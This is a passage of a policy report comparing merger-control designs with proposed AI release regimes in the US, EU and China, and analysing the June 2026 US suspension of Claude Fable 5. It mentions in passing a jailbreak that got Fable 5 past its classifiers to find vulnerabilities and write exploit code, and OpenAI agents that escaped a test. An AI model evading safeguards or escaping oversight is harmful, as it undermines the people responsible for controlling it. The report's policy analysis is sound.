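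In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared mergers that the change had newly exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. This comparison helps to rule out explanations that would have affected both groups, such as the 2001 recession. He also separated mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to raise prices, from the rest.

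Notifications fell by about 70%. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers dropped almost to zero, even though the agencies' legal power over them had not changed. Mergers between competitors rose sharply in the exempt group, and Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The British department had also assumed a deterrent effect in 2011, relying on Deloitte's estimate that for every merger the Office of Fair Trading blocked or modified, companies abandoned or modified five more on their own.

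Wollmann's study does not show that each additional merger harmed consumers, since competitors also merge for good reasons. It also cannot separate the effect of notification from that of the waiting period, because the exempt companies were exempt from both. The result is therefore strong evidence against a standstill power that depends on the regulator finding cases itself, but much weaker evidence against one with a duty to notify.

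### Illumina and Grail

The EU had the opposite difficulty when it tried to review a merger that its thresholds had missed. In September 2020 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test to detect many kinds of cancer early. Grail's rivals needed Illumina's machines to develop their own tests, and the Commission feared that Illumina would cut them off. But Grail had no sales in Europe, so the merger fell below the thresholds of the EU and its member states, despite a price of several billion dollars.

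The Commission used Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer mergers to it. It had recently begun to encourage referrals even from countries whose own laws did not cover the merger. France asked the Commission to take the case, several other countries joined the request, and the Commission accepted in April 2021. Its acceptance worked as a call-in and brought the ban on closing the merger into force.

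Illumina closed the deal anyway in August 2021, while the Commission was still reviewing it. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in July 2023 for closing early. It concluded that Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe Grail if the merger collapsed. Illumina separated from Grail in June 2024, after both the Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered it to.

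On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to accept the referral. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the ruling means the Commission cannot review a merger below the EU thresholds at the request of a country whose own thresholds the merger does not meet. The Commission then withdrew its prohibition and the fine. Illumina won on jurisdiction, more than three years after the Commission took the case, and the court did not decide whether the merger was harmful.

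Many member states have since given themselves explicit powers to call in mergers below their thresholds, and some have used them to refer cases to the Commission. Countries with no merger law can also still use the older route. Cleary Gottlieb reports that in 2025 the Commission reviewed a merger of drinks companies, referred by Luxembourg, after the deal had closed. Europe's pre-clearance system thus relies on call-ins for cases that its thresholds miss. A UK law on AI could include a call-in power from the start, but would have to define it clearly. If a regulator relied on a vague power to cover an unexpected model, it might secure years of compliance and then lose in court, or the developer might release the model in the meantime.

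### How far does the analogy hold?

The UK can tolerate missing some mergers because it can often reverse them. UK authorities found 25 mergers harmful at phase 2 between 2004–05 and the 2011 consultation, and 14 of them had closed before that in-depth review began, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. The authority could still order the buyer to sell all or part of the business. Reversal can be slow and costly, as it was for Illumina and Grail, which separated almost three years after their merger closed. A regulator could likewise suspend a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it could not suspend one that people have downloaded, or undo a cyber-attack already carried out with either. Mergers also tend to do their damage gradually, through higher prices, while a dangerous model might do a great deal of damage within days.

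The risk of reversal also gives companies a reason to seek clearance for a merger, even though the law does not require it. A company that closes a merger without notifying the CMA may have to sell what it bought, perhaps at a loss. A developer that publishes open weights faces no such risk, so only fines or criminal penalties could deter it.

The CMA also has better sources of information than an AI regulator would. Companies announce most large mergers, and customers and competitors can complain if they expect higher prices. The Office of Fair Trading relied on those complaints when it argued that it was missing few harmful mergers. The developer of an unreleased model may be the only one who knows that it exists or what it can do. This makes compulsory notification more valuable for AI than for mergers, whichever default Parliament chooses.

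A frontier model's danger is harder to measure than a company's turnover, which complicates pre-clearance. A statute can use training compute or another measurable proxy to decide which models to cover, but experience with mergers suggests that proxies miss important cases. Grail had no European turnover, and more than half of the UK's problem mergers involved targets with turnover below £70 million. After notification, competition authorities can use sales data and market shares to identify harmless mergers quickly, and the EU's simplified procedure depends on this. Nobody has an equally reliable way to show that a new frontier model is harmless, so an AI regulator might have to examine every covered model in depth. If its reviews took as long as a phase 2 merger inquiry, some models would be out of date before they launched.

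The main British objection to compulsory merger notification applies least well to frontier AI. Ministers rejected compulsory notification partly because more than a thousand companies a year would have had to file, most of them for mergers that posed no threat to competition. Few companies develop frontier models, and each releases only a few major ones a year. Even if every filing cost far more than the £69,000 that the department estimated for a merger, the total cost of notifying a regulator would be modest. Making developers wait would be a larger burden.

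## How have other governments written the two designs into AI law?

By December 2026, China required public AI services to pass a review before launch, and the European Union had a notification duty backed by a power to withdraw models. The United States had a voluntary review scheme, and members of Congress had proposed three competing bills, one with a pre-clearance rule, one with a standstill power and one that combined the two.

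### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The agencies also had to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it first.

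The 30 days come before release to those partners, so a developer that takes part would launch to the public even later, though it can decline to take part. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer cannot apply it itself, unlike a merging company, which can check its own accounts to see whether it is covered.

The order rejects pre-clearance. Its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. That wording limits officials' powers under that section but not under other laws, and later the same month the government suspended a model already on sale.

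An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days for its review. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the period to 30 days. Reports conflict on whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory. The White House either shortened a test that developers could refuse or, if the review was compulsory, dropped a waiting period it had come close to adopting.

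### The MONITOR Act

Three US bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on whether a developer needs permission to launch a model, who tests it and whether it must meet a federal safety standard.

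Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would license advanced models and require approval before their release, which makes it a pre-clearance rule. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which is not based on any such statute.

The MONITOR Act relies on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers instead of having the government test models. These assessors could help a regulator that has to decide on every covered model and has few testers of its own, but the regulator would then be approving models largely on the assessors' evidence.

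The strictness of such a rule also depends on whether a missed deadline counts as approval, as it does in EU merger control.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed pre-clearance in Congress. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have kept an advanced system out of interstate or foreign commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy would have run the programme. The testing would have included third-party evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

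### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could also issue emergency halts. Jacobs describes this "targeted emergency authority" as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft thus appears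 to make the test for blocking a release easier to meet than the test for an emergency halt.

The draft SAFE AI Act combines features of both designs. It makes testing and compliance with a federal standard conditions of release, apparently without requiring formal approval. A developer that launched a model below the standard would break the law even if no official had acted, as under a pre-clearance rule. But if a model had been tested and met the standard, the Secretary would have to act to stop its launch, as under a standstill power.

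Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, even though only the MONITOR Act requires approval for a release. One reason is that the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models directly. They give most weight to a provision that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. They think CAISI could use it to ban fully automated AI research, which a control on releases alone could not do. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

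The timetable weakens the draft considerably. The Act would start as a standstill power for emergencies, which the Secretary would get almost immediately. Most other measures, including testing and standards, would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers would probably have released several more generations of models. The sponsors were still asking for comments when they published the outline, so these terms may change.

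### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, is the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It still includes a detailed standstill power, with time limits, a hearing and a route to court.

Trahan, a Democrat, developed the original version of the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. LawAI, a legal research group, describes an earlier discussion draft by the pair, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of the Mythos model's cyber capabilities had motivated her to join. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it and removed the override of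 stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The thresholds, time limits and penalties described here come from the July text, and the revision may differ on some of them.

**Coverage and routine duties.** The bill covers models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer of such a model could face a hold. Larger companies have extra duties:

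| Tier | Annual gross revenue | AI development spending, including affiliates, over 36 months | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

None of these duties makes a developer wait for approval. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) requires each developer to publish a report on a new model's risks "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the regulator might first read the report on launch day. A large developer also needs a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The registration consists of the company's name, addresses, owners and contact details, plus a fee, and does not depend on the safety of its models.

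The verification organisations report at least every six months, and their reports need not coincide with a launch. They judge whether a developer has reduced its models' risks enough that the expected benefits outweigh them. A developer that falls short has to respond to the findings and publish a summary, but the bill doesn't penalise the shortfall itself. The developer could keep selling the model unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an order.

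**The test for a hold.** The Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving help that is not otherwise publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyber-attack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. A model that helped with thousands of small frauds would probably not qualify, since no single incident would be large enough.

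"Imminent" means present or impending. That could cover a dangerous model due for release next week, but a developer might argue that nothing is impending until someone tries to misuse the model. The same ambiguity weakens the British proposals for emergency powers.

The bill partly deals with that problem by splitting the hold into two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making a full finding. The developer normally gets notice first and can fix the problem and put its case, but the Secretary can skip this step if the risk is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

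A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must disclose the information behind it. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

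A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must justify each renewal with a new finding on the current facts. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

**Courts and penalties.** A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless it claims that the power itself is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales to an order that never became final, without any court reviewing the evidence for it. If the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The district court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but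 the hold continues during the case unless the court decides otherwise. Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 10 years.

The power applies to internal use and development as well as release, so it could have covered the OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, which stops a developer from avoiding a hold by fine-tuning the model slightly and launching it under a new name. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it probably wouldn't bind someone who had already downloaded open weights and was working alone.

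The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order issued some other way. However, an official could avoid this limit by citing a different ground, such as a national security concern that fell short of an imminent catastrophe. A British law with a similar aim would need to cover any order that effectively stopped a release, whatever reason the official gave.

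### Other American proposals

Another Senate bill, now blocked, would have required developers to give the government access to a model for testing 45 days before release. The bill would not by itself have allowed the government to refuse a release, but it would have delayed launches when developers handed over their models late. During the 45 days, officials could have used any other powers they had.

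Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were meanwhile negotiating a standstill power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that their draft would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by mid-September and had not settled how much power the government would have. Unlike the three December bills, the draft would override state AI laws.

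The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers of the most advanced systems would also have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Read strictly, this duty could prevent developers from publishing open weights for those systems, since they could not shut down other people's copies.

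None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines notification with a power to intervene. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models with comparable capabilities.

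Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets before training begins, the Commission can be notified months before launch. Unlike a merger notification, however, this does not start a waiting period, and a developer needs no clearance to launch a model in the EU.

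Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Many leading developers have also signed a code of practice that commits them to giving the Commission a safety report by the time they put a model on the market. A developer that launches without meeting its legal duties can be fined later, but it does not have to show before launch that it has met them.

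If the Commission has concerns, it can demand documents under Article 91 and test the model itself under Article 92. It can then open a structured dialogue with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding, before deciding whether to use Article 93 to "request" that the developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". But a developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

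The test for using Article 93 is surprisingly loose. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Restriction or withdrawal is more drastic, yet it need only be "necessary and appropriate". General principles of EU law, such as proportionality, would narrow that discretion, and the developer normally has a right to be heard and can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. But Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction and has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's 90-day renewals, which would make the Commission justify the restriction again.

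It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 93 to stop a first launch. The words "restrict the making available" seem broad enough, but most of the Act's duties apply to a developer once it puts a model on the market. If the Commission had serious doubts a week before launch, it might have to rely on persuasion and the threat of fines.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU therefore has only a few months' experience of enforcement, too little to show whether the Commission would withdraw a leading model that many businesses use.

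### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that covers most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A draft from April 2023 required the assessment before a service opened to the public. The final Article omits the word "before", but the CAC treats a completed filing as a condition of launch, so the pre-clearance requirement comes more from official practice than from the law's wording.

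A provider applies through the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the service. The national office then does its own review. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, presented its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when regulators approved the first group of services, about two weeks after the Measures took effect.

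The review mainly examines a service's outputs. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. In the provider's tests, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. A provider can run these tests quickly and score them against fixed targets. Determining whether a model could help someone design a weapon or would evade human control is much harder, and the filing system was not designed mainly to answer those questions.

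The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Many products built on an already filed model need only a simpler local registration instead of another full review. China's experience shows that a government can require approval for hundreds of AI services without stopping companies from launching them. It is weak evidence about how well pre-clearance would catch dangerous frontier models, partly because the Measures do not cover research, internal use or services offered only abroad.

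The laws and proposals compare as follows. The FRONTIER Act entry uses the July text.

| Law or proposal | Default for a launch | What triggers the restraint | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US, in force) | Permitted | The developer's own choice to take part | Up to 30 days of access, by agreement |
| MONITOR Act (US bill) | Forbidden | Planned release of an advanced model | Until approval |
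| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Permitted if the model has been tested and meets federal standards | Failure to meet a standard, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Until the model complies or the order ends |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Permitted | The Commerce Secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| 45-day access bill (US, blocked) | Forbidden until the government has had access for 45 days | Planned release | 45 days from access |
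| EU AI Act (in force) | Permitted | A Commission request under Article 93 | No fixed limit |
| Interim Measures (China, in force) | Forbidden in practice | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Until the filing is complete |

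## What happened when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which was already on public sale, and users went without it for 19 days. No American statute creates a standstill power over AI models, so the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model in wide public use.

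### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. The company considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyber-attack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

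Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped to test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

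On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said that the administration had asked for Amazon's feedback. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt that it had "proof".

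The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received on Friday 12 June, but even on the government's account, less than a day passed between the first complaint and the order. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1pm gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a series of calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and the models stayed up. At 5:21pm the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, containing the order, which took effect immediately.

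Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own staff. The letter did not order a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. According to Nolan, the MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. They lost access because of a decision in Washington, even though AISI had helped to test the model's safeguards.

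### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, normally uses such letters for goods and technology like computer chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in this one:

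- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, said the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he had cited the military intelligence risk. The accounts could both be true if the letter named a kind of risk without explaining how these models created it.

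The department's weakest point is that using a hosted model may not be an export, because customers never receive its weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked the power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the likely reply that giving a foreign laboratory access to Fable is equivalent to handing over the technology, because the laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers. The essay rejects that comparison. Under the rules, showing a foreigner the version of a program that computers run is not treated as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

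The order was also unusually broad. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including American allies. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, he said, but "is informed" letters do not require their formal approval (S&P Global (2026)). Officials from the Treasury and the White House had joined the calls with Amodei, so other parts of government were involved informally.

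Kessler's answer addresses only one of the two legal grounds. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it.

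No court ruled on these questions before the controls ended. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Anthropic negotiated instead and had its models back about a week later.

Because the US government used export law, the case is a poor guide to how much disruption a purpose-built standstill power would cause. The department used its power to restrict access by nationality. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them. An AI statute could have let officials require a narrower fix, such as disabling the model's security functions until Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. The case also doesn't show how well a hold would work before a model's first launch, when no customers depend on it yet.

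### Did the government's tests miss a dangerous flaw?

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If that is right, a pre-clearance rule would probably not have helped, because the same officials would have cleared the model and Amazon would still have reported the jailbreak two days after launch. At that point, only a power covering models already released could have removed the model.

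The claim of approval, however, comes from one unnamed person on Anthropic's side, and the source Axios quoted said only that officials had not objected. The tests were also voluntary, and the government had not finished designing its review framework. A regulator with a legal duty to approve or refuse the model might have tested it more thoroughly, or asked Amazon for its views before the launch.

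It is also doubtful that the jailbreak was dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

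Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but outside specialists broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those that other public models already pose. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

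The government may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear why they thought so. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out that the government did not publicly disclose a specific threat. On the public evidence, the order looks more like a needless hold than a late response to a danger that had been missed.

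A better argument for the order is that, however bad this particular jailbreak was, officials could reasonably worry about a developer that dismissed an early warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that officials would not have acted if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled models for them would stop nearly all new releases.

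### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

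So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if the government found it easier to trust a short list of known users than to trust safeguards to prevent misuse by the general public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

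*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter ending the controls set out three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

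Anthropic published a longer list of its own. It offered designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much of it the government had demanded.

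Several of these commitments concern future models and go well beyond fixing the jailbreak. The order gave the government bargaining power over Anthropic's later releases, whether or not officials intended that. Because the order had no expiry date, Anthropic lost sales for as long as the talks continued, and the government had no deadline for justifying the restriction.

### Was the order political leverage?

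Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 27 August federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as reported in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The ruling concerned the Pentagon's actions, not the export order, but it makes a retaliatory motive easier to believe.

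Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and said it was based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts.

The department insists that the order was about security. Kessler told Congress that it was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when he refused. Sacks denied that the order had any link to the Pentagon dispute.

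Several facts support the department. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, officials tried to get the model withdrawn voluntarily, and within two weeks the government had also restricted a model from OpenAI. However, officials took no action against models that could reproduce Amazon's results. An administration official told Axios that those models were less capable than Mythos. That difference is a reason to watch Mythos more closely, but it does not show that Amazon's technique had unlocked any unusual capability.

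The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, condemns the administration's handling of AI but accepts that the order may have been legitimate (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). A real security concern and hostility towards the company could both have played a part. Without a published finding that explains the evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

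### Informal approval after June

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. After the company showed officials what the model could do, they asked for a limited release, so OpenAI instead gave access to about 20 customers approved by the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

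Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was responding to a request, with no published order behind it. Refusal must have looked risky after what had happened to its rival two weeks earlier. But fear of the same treatment may not fully explain OpenAI's response. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

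The government's role then appeared to grow. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that gives selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who could join these programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

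The White House denied that it approves releases. An official said that cooperation was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz (2026)). But in evidence to Congress that month, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not go through the voluntary reviews set up by Executive Order 14409.

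*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework for those reviews by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain has a direct interest in the second question after AISI's access was interrupted in September.

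Critics on both left and right describe the arrangement as a form of licensing. The Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. A developer can launch without asking and not break the executive order, as the White House says, but an administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the government first. For those models, the system works much like a pre-clearance rule backed by the threat of export controls, with no published test for which models it covers and no public deadline for a decision.

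The evidence that this is a settled system is still weak. Much of it comes from unnamed sources, and the clearest examples involve two companies over a few weeks. But the GPT-5.6 episode shows that a government can delay a launch without issuing a hold, if the developer believes it might issue one.

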